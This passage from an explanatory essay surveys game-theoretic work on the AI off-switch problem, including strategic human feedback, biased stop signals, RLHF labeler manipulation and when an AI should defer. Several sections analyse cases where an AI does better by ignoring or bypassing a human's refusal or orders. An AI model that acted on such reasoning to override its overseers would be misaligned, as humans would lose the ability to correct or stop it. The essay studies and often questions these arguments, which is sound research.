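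A slightly unreliable channel can help both the manager and the director. In *Noisy talk*, Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) use the same example but replace one message in 126 with a random one. The message for the smallest projects may now be an error, so the director responds to it with a budget of 10 instead of 2. This is closer to what the manager of a tiny project wants, so she becomes willing to reveal more. She now distinguishes needs below 4, needs from 4 to 32, and needs above 32, and the director's average loss falls from 308 to 300. With a bias between 25 and 50, a noisy channel can carry some information when a noiseless one carries none.

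This doesn't contradict Blackwell's theorem about garbling, because here the noise changes what the manager chooses to say.

### Persuasion without lying

A sender who can't lie may still choose which information to gather. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible and a judge who wants correct verdicts. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, for instance which forensic tests to order, but the law requires him to report the results in full.

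His best investigation always reports "guilty" for a guilty defendant, and also does so for three-sevenths of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, this gives:

| | Result is "guilty" | Result is "innocent" |
|---|---|---|
| 30 guilty defendants | 30 | 0 |
| 70 innocent defendants | 30 | 40 |

The judge convicts 60 people although she knows that 70 are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. Her decision is still rational because half of the people with a "guilty" result are guilty, so convicting them is as good as acquitting them, and the model assumes that she convicts when indifferent. If the investigation implicated any more innocent people, she would acquit everyone.

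The judge reaches the right verdict in 70 cases. The investigation changes 60 verdicts but has no value to her, because without it she would acquit everyone and also be right in 70 cases. A perfectly accurate investigation would make her right every time but give the prosecutor only 30 convictions.

The prosecutor gains only because he has to report honestly. If he could invent results, he would always say "guilty", and the judge would ignore him and acquit everyone. An AI could be in the judge's position if a person with other aims designed the tests or alarms it relied on. The AI might then change its behaviour often, and be right to do so each time, without benefiting from the information.

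### A biased answer about the hotel

Both models help show what a biased stop signal is worth to an AI that is free to ignore it. Suppose Rob now books hotels for Alice's employer, and U is the value of a booking to the firm. Rob again thinks U is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, so booking without asking is worth 40 on average. Alice knows U, but each booking also gives her paperwork, which she counts as a loss of b and the firm ignores. She therefore says yes only if U is at least b. Rob knows b.

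Alice refuses with probability (b + 10)/100, and the bookings she refuses are worth (b − 10)/2 on average. If Rob heeds her refusals, the firm avoids those bookings, so her answer is worth:

(b + 10)/100 × (10 − b)/2 = 0.5 − b²/200

| Alice's bias b | How often she refuses | Average value of what she refuses | Value of her answer to Rob |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | −5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 15% | −2.5 | 0.375 |
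| 8 | 18% | −1 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 30% | 5 | 0 |

Once b is above 10, Alice refuses so many good bookings that a refused booking is worth making on average. Rob then books regardless of her answer, so her answer is worth exactly zero. It would be worth less than zero only if Rob had to obey her.

If Rob were less confident, he could tolerate more bias. If he thought U was equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, Alice's answer would be worth 8 − b²/200 to him, and he would heed her until b reached 40. A bias of 10 would lower the value of her answer only from 8 to 7.5, though the same bias makes it worthless when Rob is confident.

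The formula also covers a bias towards approval. If Alice collects loyalty points and so approves any booking worth at least −5, her answer is again worth 0.375. Rob can trust every refusal, but Alice fails to refuse bookings worth between −5 and 0. At a bias of −10, she approves every booking.

Rob may not know how biased Alice is. Suppose some employees have no bias and others have a bias of 20, and Rob can't tell them apart. Rob gains 0.5 on average by listening to an unbiased employee and loses 1.5 by listening to a biased one, so he should listen only if more than three-quarters of employees are unbiased.

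The calculation changes if Rob's objective is wrong. Suppose each booking costs the firm 20 in fees that the developers forgot to include. Alice refuses whenever U is below 20, exactly as she would if she were avoiding paperwork. Rob treats her as biased and books everything, which is worth 20 on average after fees, while obeying her would be worth 24.5. Her refusals are worth nothing by Rob's measure and 4.5 by the correct one, and he can't tell from the refusals alone which measure is right. The theory of biased senders is about how a receiver can protect its own objective, so it doesn't help the humans if that objective is wrong.

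Alice can do better if, like the prosecutor, she can commit to a rule. Suppose her bias is 20 and she sets the booking software to reject every hotel worth less than 10, and can't change this later. The rejected hotels are worth 0 on average, so Rob is only just willing to follow the software. Alice avoids a fifth of the bookings and gains 4, while the firm gains nothing. She couldn't get this result by promising to refuse only hotels worth less than 10, because Rob knows she would also want to refuse one worth 15.

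A second source of information can make the receiver worse off, even if that source is honest. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* shows that this can happen when the sender has to spend money or effort to reveal information that the receiver can verify. Suppose Alice would lose 4 if Rob booked a bad hotel, and proving to him that it is bad takes effort worth 1. She will always supply the proof. If Rob also has a review site that catches 80% of bad hotels, and Alice can't tell beforehand which ones, her proof would save her only 0.8 on average. She therefore stops supplying it, and Rob goes from avoiding every bad hotel to avoiding four in five.

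### When the AI learns from the answer

An AI that remembers Alice's answers gives her another reason to distort them. Suppose tonight's hotel is worth 8 to the firm and the paperwork is worth −5 to Alice, who counts both and so would otherwise approve the booking. But Rob will take a yes as a reason to book similar hotels on ten later nights, when each will be worth only 2 to the firm. Alice would lose 3 on each of those nights. By refusing tonight, she gives up 3 to avoid losing 30, while the firm misses bookings worth 28 in total. When Alice and Rob shared a payoff, refusing a good room to prevent bad bookings later helped them both, but here it benefits Alice at the firm's expense.

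Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in an earlier paper also called *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, describe this as a balance between two phases. In the learning phase, people show the AI what they want and experience the immediate results. In the deployment phase, the AI acts on what it has learned. The longer deployment lasts compared with learning, the less people care about those immediate results and the more they may gain by misleading the AI.

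People may also hide something that the AI would use against them. For example, suppose an AI sets the daily pace of a packing line. Half of the packers can pack at most 100 boxes an hour and half at most 60, but the AI doesn't know which kind a given packer is. Its aim is to get as many boxes packed as possible. A packer wants slack, the difference between her limit and the pace, so a fast packer gets 10 at a pace of 90 and 40 at a pace of 60. If she halts the line for the day, she gets 0 and packs nothing.

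The AI could try a pace of 90 on the first of two days to find out who is fast. Slow packers would have to halt the line. A fast packer who kept up would get 10 that day, but the AI would then know her limit and set the pace at 100 the next day, leaving her with 0. If she halts the line, the AI can't tell her from a slow packer, so it will drop the pace to 60, since 60 boxes for certain is better than an even chance of 100 or nothing. She then gets 0 on the first day and 40 on the second. Because that total is higher than the 10 she would get by keeping up, she halts the line too.

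The AI therefore learns nothing from the test and loses a day's work. It would do better to set the pace at 60 on both days, even though half the packers could manage 100. Economists call this the ratchet effect. In Soviet factories, for example, managers avoided beating their production targets because planners would respond by raising them.

A fast packer would keep up at 90 if the AI couldn't remember what she had done, because a slack of 10 is better than none. The AI's ability to learn from halts makes them uninformative. It also makes them less useful for safety, since the AI can't tell a struggling packer from one who is pretending.

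### Several people sharing one AI

With several people, an incentive to misreport can arise without repetition or private costs. Suppose three flatmates want the heating at 18, 20 and 25 degrees, and an AI sets it to the average of their requests. If they are all honest, the AI chooses 21, but the third can get 25 by asking for 37.

The third flatmate's best request is three times the temperature they want, minus the other two requests. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues show that nearly the same trick works on a standard method of learning from demonstrations, in which the AI matches the average of what people show it. A person can quickly calculate the most effective misleading demonstration, so the AI can't rely on the calculation being too hard.

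The earlier paper by Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues tested this in a small simulated grid with two people. The second person cared about two features of the grid. She did best by demonstrating honestly when the first person cared only about one of those two features. When the first person cared only about a third feature, she did better by taking a path that she wouldn't have chosen for its own sake. So whether someone has a reason to mislead an AI can depend on who else the AI serves.

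The flatmates could solve their problem by having the AI choose the median request. The median is 20, and the third flatmate can't raise it by asking for 37 or any other temperature above 20. This works because each flatmate has one favourite temperature and likes other temperatures less the further they are from it.

Many choices don't have such a simple structure. *Gibbard-Satterthwaite Games for k-Approval Voting Rules* (2017) explains the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which shows that under any non-dictatorial voting rule with at least three candidates, each of whom can win, a voter can sometimes gain by misreporting their ranking. Fickinger and colleagues apply this to an AI that learns from several people's demonstrations. If the demonstrations matter little in themselves, an AI that never gives anyone a reason to mislead it must either obey one person or restrict itself to two outcomes.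 If it may also choose at random, it can only mix rules that are nearly as limited.

They try to solve this problem with demonstrations that have consequences of their own. Suppose a person's payoffs are whole numbers from 0 to M. If she does anything other than her favourite task, she loses at least 1, while she could gain at most M by influencing the AI's choice. If her own work matters to her more than M times as much as the AI's action, she should do the task she likes best, and the AI can learn from that.

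People also have less reason to lie when the group's choice is only part of what is at stake for them. Fickinger and colleagues consider three people choosing among three options by plurality vote. If voting has no direct consequences, a third of the possible preferences can give a voter a reason to lie. If each voter also receives the option they vote for, and it matters to them as much as the group's choice, the share falls to a ninth.

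The same idea would work on the biased Alice. If the firm charged her c for each refusal, she would refuse only when U was below b − c. Setting c equal to b would cancel her bias and restore the full 0.5. But the firm would have to know her bias, and the same charge would lead an unbiased employee to approve harmful bookings. A charge for using an off switch would be much worse, because it would discourage people from pressing it in an emergency.

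### Strategic feedback in training

Developers of language models already combine signals from many people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, labelers compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that labelers become strategic once they understand how the developer combines their comparisons. The usual ways of combining comparisons behave like the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point for each option ranked below it. A labeler can therefore help her favourite answer by ranking its main rival below answers she thinks are worse.

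Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) give an example with two labelers in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. We can retell it as a choice between two styles of legal advice. The first labeler cares only about detail and the second only about plain language. Style A scores 1/2 on both qualities, while Style B scores 3/4 on detail and 0 on plain language.

| | Style A | Style B |
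|---|---|---|
| First labeler's payoff | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Second labeler's payoff | 1/2 | 0 |
| True total | 1 | 3/4 |
| Apparent total if the first labeler pretends to dislike plain language | 1/2 | 3/4 |

If both labelers are honest, the developer picks style A, which has the higher total. If the first labeler pretends to dislike plain language as much as she likes detail, style B appears better, so the developer picks it. Her payoff rises from 1/2 to 3/4, but the true total falls from 1 to 3/4.

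The damage can be much greater. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that under one method they study, a single strategic labeler can reduce the total from its maximum to almost nothing. She claims to care enormously about a feature that nobody values, including her, but that comes with the option she slightly prefers.

They also prove that fully protecting against misreporting can greatly reduce the total value to the labelers. With k labelers, any strategyproof method, meaning one where no labeler can ever gain by misreporting, will in some cases achieve no more than 1/k of the best possible total. For example, suppose ten labelers each have a different favourite, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to anyone else, and all ten have the same second choice, worth nearly 1 to each. The second choice would give a total of nearly 10, but letting one labeler decide gives only about 1, even if that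 labeler is picked at random.

Picking someone at random at least removes any reason to lie. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies this method, along with rules that put each issue to a separate vote, as ways to let people influence an AI without rewarding dishonesty.

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a version of the median instead. The developer estimates how much each labeler values each feature, takes the median for each feature, and chooses the model that does best under the most pessimistic estimates consistent with the data. This is only approximately strategyproof, because estimation errors can give labelers a small incentive to lie. The bound on what a labeler can gain by lying is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of comparisons she makes, so four times as many comparisons roughly halve it. As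 the numbers of labelers and comparisons grow, the chosen model's total value to the labelers approaches the best possible.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, which has the added assumption that the developer can adjust each feature independently of the others. In the legal example, the developer would have to be able to add detail without making the language less plain. That is often impossible with real answers, and then the guarantee doesn't apply.

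Payments are another possibility. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes methods in the style of the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which charges each person for the loss their report causes others. In the legal example, the first labeler's lie deprives the second of 1/2, so the first would pay 1/2. Her payoff from lying would then be 3/4 − 1/2 = 1/4, less than the 1/2 she would get for telling the truth. The survey also mentions peer prediction, which uses payments to elicit honest opinions when nobody can immediately check them. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical.

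Some models give people no reason to lie. In *The Alignment Game* (2025), two parties repeatedly select which of an AI's outputs go into its later training, and neither can gain by misreporting its preferences, whatever the other reports. But *The Alignment Game* also proves that fairness, symmetric influence and coverage of different preferences can't all hold in its model, so honest reports don't settle whose preferences will shape the AI.

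In *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, Hao and Duan (2026) study feedback that continues over many rounds, such as drivers telling a navigation service which of two traffic reports is right. A driver who wants more influence may exaggerate, as weather forecasters are known to overstate the chance of rain. Hao and Duan measure regret, the total shortfall compared with relying on the most accurate person all along. They prove that regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds under both the median and a common method of estimating reliability, so the service never stops making avoidable errors. The median fails even when everyone is honest, because it never gives full weight to the most accurate person.

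Their remedy is to check each report later and give more weight to people who turn out to be right. They prove that this makes honest reporting the best strategy, and that regret then grows only with the square root of the number of rounds. Over 100 times as many rounds, total regret is about 10 times as large, so the average regret per round is about a tenth as large.

But the service must be able to find out the truth afterwards. A traffic service can, because California has nearly 40,000 sensors in its road surfaces, which record congestion whatever the drivers reported. A stop signal is harder to check. If Rob cancels a booking because Alice said no, nobody stays at the hotel, and Rob may never learn whether she was right. He could check some of her refusals by booking anyway, but an AI that sometimes ignores a stop signal to test the human's honesty gives up much of the safety the switch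 was meant to provide.

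## Listening to the signal and being bound by it

Even someone choosing alone can do worse by following information. When a bad phone line flips half of the tipster's forecasts about Red Rum, a bettor who can ignore the tip still expects 10 cents. But a bettor who has promised to follow the tip will bet on a random half of the races and expect only 5 cents. The promise alone causes the difference, since no other player has reacted to the bettor and the tipster hasn't lied.

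An AI that defers is similarly committed to stopping when the human says no, so the value of deferring depends on how often she is wrong and how bad her mistakes are.

### How many wrong answers Rob can afford

In Neth's hotel example, with values from −10 to 90, Rob thinks there is a 90% chance that Alice would like the hotel, in which case it is worth 45 on average, and a 10% chance that she would dislike it, in which case it is worth −5 on average. Let e be the chance that her answer is wrong, whichever is the case. If Rob must obey, he books a good hotel with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e:

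value of deferring = 0.9 × (1 − e) × 45 − 0.1 × e × 5 = 40.5 − 41e

Booking without asking is worth 40, so Rob should stop deferring once e is above 0.5/41, or about 1.2%.

| Share of answers that are wrong | Rob must obey | Rob hears the answer, then decides |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40.5 | 40.5 |
| 1% | 40.09 | 40.09 |
| 2% | 39.68 | 40 |
| 10% | 36.4 | 40 |
| 50% | 20 | 40 |

The limit is so low because refusing a good hotel loses much more than accepting a bad one. Suppose Rob makes 1,000 proposals and 2% of the answers are wrong. Alice refuses 116 times. She is right in 98 of those cases, which avoids a total loss of 490. In the other 18, she turns down a hotel she would have liked, which loses 810 in total. Most of her refusals are correct, but Rob would still do better to ignore them all.

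If U is equally likely to be anything from −m to M, and M is larger than m, the limit on e is m²/(M² + m²). With a range from −1 to 99, Rob would stop deferring if more than about one answer in 10,000 was wrong. Neth concludes more generally that for any error rate above zero, an AI can be confident enough to do better by not deferring.

Engineers may be able to fix a noisy communication channel, but they can't stop people from lying about what they want or deceiving themselves about it. Neth adds that people may also mislead an AI for strategic reasons. An AI designed to assume that every answer is honest would do badly at the many tasks that require an accurate picture of human psychology, such as playing the negotiation game Diplomacy.

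Neth's other argument is that some AIs may avoid the information even if they remain free to ignore it. An AI that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may refuse to look at evidence because it might mislead the AI into a bad choice. An AI that works with ranges of probabilities may also refuse, as in the example of the lottery ticket and the unrelated event. Designers could have good reasons to build such AIs, since many people are averse to risk and ambiguity.

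Good's theorem also requires an agent to be certain that it will update by Bayes' rule. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, so real systems can at best approximate it, and a sophisticated AI would know that its updating might go wrong. If an agent has any such doubt, there is some decision in which it should turn down free information, though such decisions may be rare. The argument from wrong answers is more worrying because it applies even to an ideally rational AI, and an error rate of only 1.2% is enough in an ordinary example.

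### Mistakes on close calls

The calculation so far assumes that Alice is as likely to be wrong about a hotel worth 80 as about one worth 1. A biased human makes mistakes of a different kind. When Alice books for her employer and counts her paperwork as a loss of b, she refuses every booking worth less than b to the firm. An AI that could ignore her would at worst get nothing from her answer. If Rob must obey her, he books only when U is between b and 90:

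value of deferring = (90² − b²)/200 = 40.5 − b²/200

| Alice's bias b | Rob must obey | Rob hears the answer, then decides |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.5 | 40.5 |
| 10 | 40 | 40 |
| 20 | 38.5 | 40 |
| 30 | 36 | 40 |
| 60 | 22.5 | 40 |
| 90 | 0 | 40 |

Rob does better by deferring as long as b is below 10, which is also the largest loss he thinks a booking could cause. The match isn't a coincidence. If U is equally likely to be anything from −m to M, with M above m, then:

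- booking without asking is worth (M² − m²)/(2 × (M + m))
- deferring is worth (M² − b²)/(2 × (M + m))

Deferring is better exactly when b is less than m. The bookings that Alice refuses range in value from −m to b, so they are bad on average only if b is less than m. So the more doubt Rob has, the more bias he can accept from Alice, as when he was free to ignore her.

At a bias of 10, Alice refuses every booking worth between 0 and 10, so 10% of her answers are wrong by the firm's standard. If her mistakes were random, Rob should stop deferring once they reached 1.2% of her answers. He can tolerate many more biased mistakes because each loses only 5 on average. An AI that counted wrong answers without considering which bookings she got wrong would stop deferring much too early.

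Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study a human whose mistakes also tend to be small. She is "noisily rational", which means that she allows an action worth U with probability

p(U) = 1/(1 + e^(−U/β))

In this formula e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and β measures how poor her judgement is. If β is 5, she approves a hotel worth 5 73% of the time, but she wrongly refuses one worth 50 only about once in 22,000 times. If Rob's beliefs run from −10 to 90, about 6% of her answers would be wrong, and deferring would still be worth 40.2.

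| How Alice goes wrong | Share of wrong answers at which Rob should stop deferring |
|---|---|
| At random | 1.2% |
| Mostly on close calls (noisily rational) | about 8% |
| By refusing everything worth less than b | 10% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also give a formula for an AI whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The AI's incentive to defer is

Δ = σ² × E[p′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

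Here p′(U) is the rate at which the human becomes more likely to allow an action as its value rises, so the first term is large when the AI is unsure and the human responds strongly to what is good for her. Pr(C) is the chance that she overrules the AI's best guess. The second term is what the AI would lose if something unrelated to U, such as lightning, overruled it equally often. If she answers by tossing a coin, the first term is zero and Pr(C) is one-half. An AI that expects an action to be worth 40 would then lose 20 by asking, as in the last row of the table for random errors.

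Their example of a human whom an AI shouldn't obey is a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car. They think a responsible car wouldn't offer the child an off switch, because the car has little doubt about what it should do and the toddler can't judge whether the car is doing it. Both terms of the formula count against deferring to the child.

### An opponent in place of an error

A human who answers wrongly is not a rational player, so the off-switch game doesn't fit standard game theory well. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) replaces her with a rational player whose aims are uncertain. With some probability, this player has the same payoff as the AI and answers correctly. Otherwise, she has the opposite payoff and gives the wrong answer on purpose. The off-switch game then becomes a lottery between a common-payoff game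 and a zero-sum game, and the AI doesn't know which one it is in.

Their model lets the human be better at recognizing good actions than bad ones, or the reverse. Let g be the chance that she answers correctly when the action is good, and h the chance when it is bad. The action goes ahead if it is good and she is right, or if it is bad and she is wrong, so:

value of deferring = P(good) × g × (average value if good) + P(bad) × (1 − h) × (average value if bad)

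(The printed theorem has h where this formula has 1 − h, but its proof has the correct term.) No other details of the AI's beliefs matter, so designers don't have to assume a bell curve or a particular kind of noise.

For Rob the formula gives 40.5 × g − 0.5 × (1 − h). If Alice never refuses a good hotel but approves half of the bad ones, deferring is worth 40.25, which is still more than booking without asking. If she catches every bad hotel but refuses 2% of the good ones, deferring is worth 39.69, which is less than booking without asking. A confident AI therefore has much more reason to defer to a careless supervisor than to a slightly overcautious one. That is a troubling result for an off switch, because most people would want whoever controls it to be cautious.

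The formula is also the same for malice and error. A 2% chance that Alice is a saboteur lowers Rob's payoff exactly as much as a 2% chance that the line reverses her answer. This holds when Rob must obey a single answer. Over many rounds the difference would matter, because a saboteur can plan ahead.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, call it counterintuitive to model an irrational human as trying to minimize her own payoff. They also object that the AI in that model never learns what she prefers. In their version, she first reports some choices between pairs of options, such as two amounts of butter in a risotto. The AI uses these to estimate her tastes and then decides whether to try a new recipe, leave the decision to her or do nothing. She chooses almost at random between options she can barely tell apart, but reliably when the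 difference is large. Benavoli and colleagues again find that the AI leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about her preferences. They also find that she has no incentive to lie in her reports, as one would expect when the AI's only aim is to satisfy her preferences.

### Robots that hear an order and then decide

If obeying can be worse than listening, one option is to let the AI listen to the human without having to obey her. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, compare obeying with listening over many rounds. In each round, a human orders a robot to take one of several actions. An obedient robot follows the order, while the other robot treats all her orders so far as evidence about what she wants and takes the action that looks best for her.

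Milli and colleagues prove that if the second robot's model of the human is correct, it never does worse on average than the obedient one. The two behave identically only if the human never makes a mistake. Otherwise the second robot gains by sometimes disobeying, and in the long run it follows her orders only when they are the best ones. If she makes many mistakes, it eventually gains more by disobeying, but it takes longer to learn what she wants because her orders are poorer evidence.

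These theorems apply Good's theorem to orders. A robot that can ignore an order can't expect to lose by hearing it. The theorems also depend on the robot's model being right, and Milli and colleagues think it almost certainly won't be. Their simulations vary how many features of an action the robot takes into account. If the robot includes irrelevant features, it obeys more than it should but still does better than if it always obeyed. It obeys less than it should when features are missing, and can then do worse than if it had followed every order.

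Suppose Rob's model of Alice covers price and location but not whether a hotel has a lift, and Alice can't climb stairs. If she keeps refusing cheap, central hotels, Rob will conclude that she often makes mistakes. The more such refusals he sees, the more confidently he will overrule her. Milli and colleagues warn that the advantage of letting a robot overrule a person can easily become a disadvantage.

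Such a robot will disobey some orders even if they are the first it receives. Suppose it scores each hotel by a weighted sum of its features, and one of three hotels is exactly halfway between the other two on every feature. No set of weights makes the middle hotel the best of the three, so the robot won't book it when she asks.

"Should Robots be Obedient?" suggests two precautions. The first is to give the robot a model with too many features rather than too few. The second is a trial period in which the robot obeys every order and records how often it would have followed an order if that order had been its only evidence. With the learning method the paper recommends, this should happen nearly every time. If it doesn't, the robot's model is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying. In the paper's simulations, a trial of ten orders improved the results when features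 were missing and did no harm when none were.

The method Milli and colleagues recommend picks the preferences that would make the human's orders most likely, without using prior beliefs about what people want. A robot with a perfect model could do better with another method. But a robot using this one follows the first order at least as readily as it would with any other method they consider, and its actions don't change if it misjudges how error-prone the human is. They conclude that robots should one day decide intelligently when to obey, but that for now designers should "err on the side of obedience".

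### Handing over the decision

Economists have long asked whether a boss should let a better-informed subordinate decide, or ask for her advice and then decide. An AI that defers is like the boss who delegates, and an AI that listens and then chooses is like the boss who asks for advice. The best-known answer comes from *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002), which shows that the boss should delegate unless the conflict of interest is large compared with the boss's uncertainty.

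The finance director and the manager show why. If the director lets a manager with a bias of 10 set the budget, she takes exactly $10,000 more than her project needs, and the director's loss is 10², or 100. That is much less than the 308 the director loses by keeping control and relying on her messages, even at their most informative:

| Manager's bias | Director's loss if the director decides | Director's loss if the manager decides |
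|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 1 |
| 5 | 159 | 25 |
| 10 | 308 | 100 |
| 20 | 608 | 400 |
| 30 | 833 | 900 |

Delegation is better until the bias reaches about 29. The director gains by giving up control because the manager then has no reason to be vague.

A promise to obey never helps Rob in the hotel example because he can only book or not book, whereas a budget can be any size. *Accept or Reject?* (Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Norman Sørensen, 2014) analyses such yes-or-no decisions, for example a bank's decision on a loan that its loan officer is paid to get approved. It shows that if the expert's advice has any influence, the outcome is the same as if she had made the decision herself. If she is too biased for the boss to follow her advice, delegation is strictly worse than keeping control.

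Rob and Alice fit this pattern. When b is below 10, she gives the same answers whether or not Rob has to obey, and he gets 40.5 − b²/200 either way. Above 10, he gets 40 if he is free and less if he is bound. So Dessein's argument for giving up control doesn't apply to a simple off switch. It might apply if Rob were choosing how much to spend on Alice's trip. She could then exaggerate her needs, and Rob might do better by promising to spend whatever she asked than by trying to guess how much she was exaggerating.

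Garfagnini and colleagues also find that a boss with some private information does strictly better by asking for advice than by looking at that information and then deciding whether to delegate. A boss who asks for advice can combine it with the private information, whereas delegating leaves part of that information unused.

A boss can choose a middle course between full control and full delegation by letting the expert decide but keeping a veto, much as an AI might carry out a human's instructions while reserving the right to refuse. Dessein finds that keeping a veto usually makes the boss worse off unless the conflict is extreme. In Marino's (2007) model, from *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, a veto instead beats delegation at any feasible level of conflict if it leads the expert to drop poor proposals.

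The boss can also limit the expert's options. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, study a manager and a worker who must choose one of three projects. Suppose they want the same project 60% of the time, and the rest of the time the worker's favourite is the manager's least favourite. With the payoffs in their experiment, the manager expects 60 from letting the worker choose freely, 64 from always imposing the safest project, and 70 from ruling out only the project that the worker would abuse.

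An off switch is also a limited form of delegation, because the human can allow or stop what the AI proposes but can't make it do anything else. This limit protects against some harmful orders, but the human can still refuse out of bias or by mistake.

In the experiment, when managers could choose between hearing a message and delegating, they delegated only 29% to 37% of the time. When they did delegate, they allowed the worker fewer options if the worker's interests were further from their own.

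### Whether disobeying would be a mistake

If Alice's answers are unreliable enough, Rob serves her better by booking without asking. On this view, the AI in Neth's example is doing its job, and Milli and colleagues likewise argue that an AI shouldn't always obey people who make mistakes. Designers who wanted Rob to obey anyway would be asking him to do something he expects to be worse for her. Some designers do want that, and require the AI to defer regardless of how useful the answer is.

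Neth accepts that Rob is acting rationally given what he believes. The trouble is that everything now depends on his prior, meaning the probabilities he starts with. Suppose the hotels Rob finds are really worth anything from −40 to 60 to Alice, but his designers have made him believe that the range is −10 to 90. These are the average payoffs to Alice:

| | All her answers are right | 2% of her answers are wrong |
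|---|---|---|
| Rob's prior is correct | 18 | 17.5 |
| Rob's prior is too optimistic | 18 | 10 |

If her answers are always right, the mistake in the prior does no harm, because Rob asks either way and her refusals correct him. The original argument was so attractive because designers can't write down exactly what people want, and it suggested they wouldn't have to, since an uncertain AI would let people stop it. But if 2% of her answers are wrong, an optimistic Rob never asks, so she can't correct him. Neth thinks specifying the right prior over human preferences is presumably as hard as specifying the preferences themselves.

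The stakes can be much higher than a hotel room. Russell imagines an AI with a plan that would stop climate change but permanently turn the sky orange. If the AI were confident in the plan and slightly doubted that people's answers would reveal what they really wanted, it might go ahead without asking. Neth argues that even one such case could be catastrophic if it can't be undone. We also have no good reason to think such cases would be extremely rare, since people often send misleading signals about what they want.

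Supporters of the original argument could reply that high stakes are also a reason to ask. Suppose Rob keeps his optimistic beliefs about ordinary hotels but adds a one-in-a-thousand chance that a booking would be a disaster worth −10,000. Booking without asking is then worth about 30 instead of 40, and Rob should defer as long as no more than about 21% of Alice's answers are wrong, compared with 1.2% before he considered the possible disaster.

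This makes the designers' task easier than Neth suggests, at least for plans that could go disastrously wrong. They don't need to get the whole prior right as long as the AI gives enough weight to the chance of disaster. But that weight has to stay high enough as the AI learns more. An AI that has seen thousands of bookings go well may lower its estimate of the danger until it stops asking. And if the AI never considers that people might mind an orange sky, caution about other disasters won't make it ask about that one.

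## Shared goals but different knowledge

So far, Alice's wrong answers have come from noise, bias or poor judgement. A person can also answer wrongly because the AI knows something she doesn't. *The Off-Switch Game* rules this out by assuming the human knows exactly what the action is worth. Garber and colleagues drop that assumption and keep the others: the human and the AI share a payoff, she is perfectly rational, and asking her is free. They find that the best joint plan still sometimes has the AI decide without asking her.

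### A request to delete files

In their main example, a human asks an AI to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The AI has code for the job, and only the AI knows whether it is legacy code, which suits version 1.0, or modern code, which suits version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth:

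| Human's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Suppose the AI always waits for her decision. On version 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth 2 on average, so she allows it. The two versions are equally likely, so the plan's expected payoff is 1.

The AI does better if it runs legacy code immediately and waits for the human only when the code is modern. Legacy code earns 3 or −1, depending on her system. She still refuses on version 1.0 and allows on version 2.0, so modern code earns 0 or 5. The average payoff is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75, and no other plan does as well.

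The AI bypasses her because both her answers about legacy code would be wrong. She would refuse it on version 1.0, where it is worth 3, and allow it on version 2.0, where it loses 1. She can't tell which code the AI has, and more is at stake with modern code, so she reasonably gives the answers that suit modern code.

The AI still needs her, though. If it never waited, it would earn only 0.5, because it can't tell whether modern code will work or crash the computer.

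### Who knows more

The player who knows more can safely make the decision. Garber and colleagues call a player's observation redundant if it adds nothing about the state of the world to what the other player has observed. They prove two results:

- If the AI's observation is redundant, some best plan has the AI always defer.
- If the human's observation is redundant, some best plan has the AI never defer.

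The original off-switch game is an example of the first case, since the AI knows nothing that the human doesn't. But the human doesn't have to know everything. If the AI couldn't tell legacy code from modern code, it could always defer to her, even though she wouldn't know which it was either.

In the second case, the AI can observe everything the human observes, including her preferences. Like the AI that has finished learning, it has nothing to gain from her decision, which is less welcome for anyone who wants a working off switch.

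These results suggest that an AI would defer more if people told the human more or the AI less. Either change can have the opposite effect. In a variant of the file-deletion game, the human has one of three versions and the AI has one of two types of code, all equally likely:

| Human's system | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

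If the human can see only the first digit of her version number, she refuses the code on both older versions and allows it on version 2.0. The AI always waits, and they earn 1 on average.

Now suppose she can see the whole version number. She still refuses on version 1.0, but on version 1.1 the code is worth 0.5 on average, so she allows it. If the AI still waited with both types, they would earn 1.17. But they can earn 1.33 if the AI runs type A immediately and waits only with type B.

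When the human saw only the first digit, her refusals of type A code were useful overall, because they avoided a loss of 2 on version 1.1 and gave up a gain of only 1 on version 1.0. Once she can recognize version 1.1, she allows the code there for the sake of type B. She now refuses type A only on version 1.0, where it would have helped. With more information, she makes better decisions on average but worse decisions about type A, so the AI stops asking her about it.

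An AI that knows less may also wait less. In another example, an AI offers to fix all the bugs in a programmer's code. It can see how many bugs there are, and only she knows whether she is a novice or an expert:

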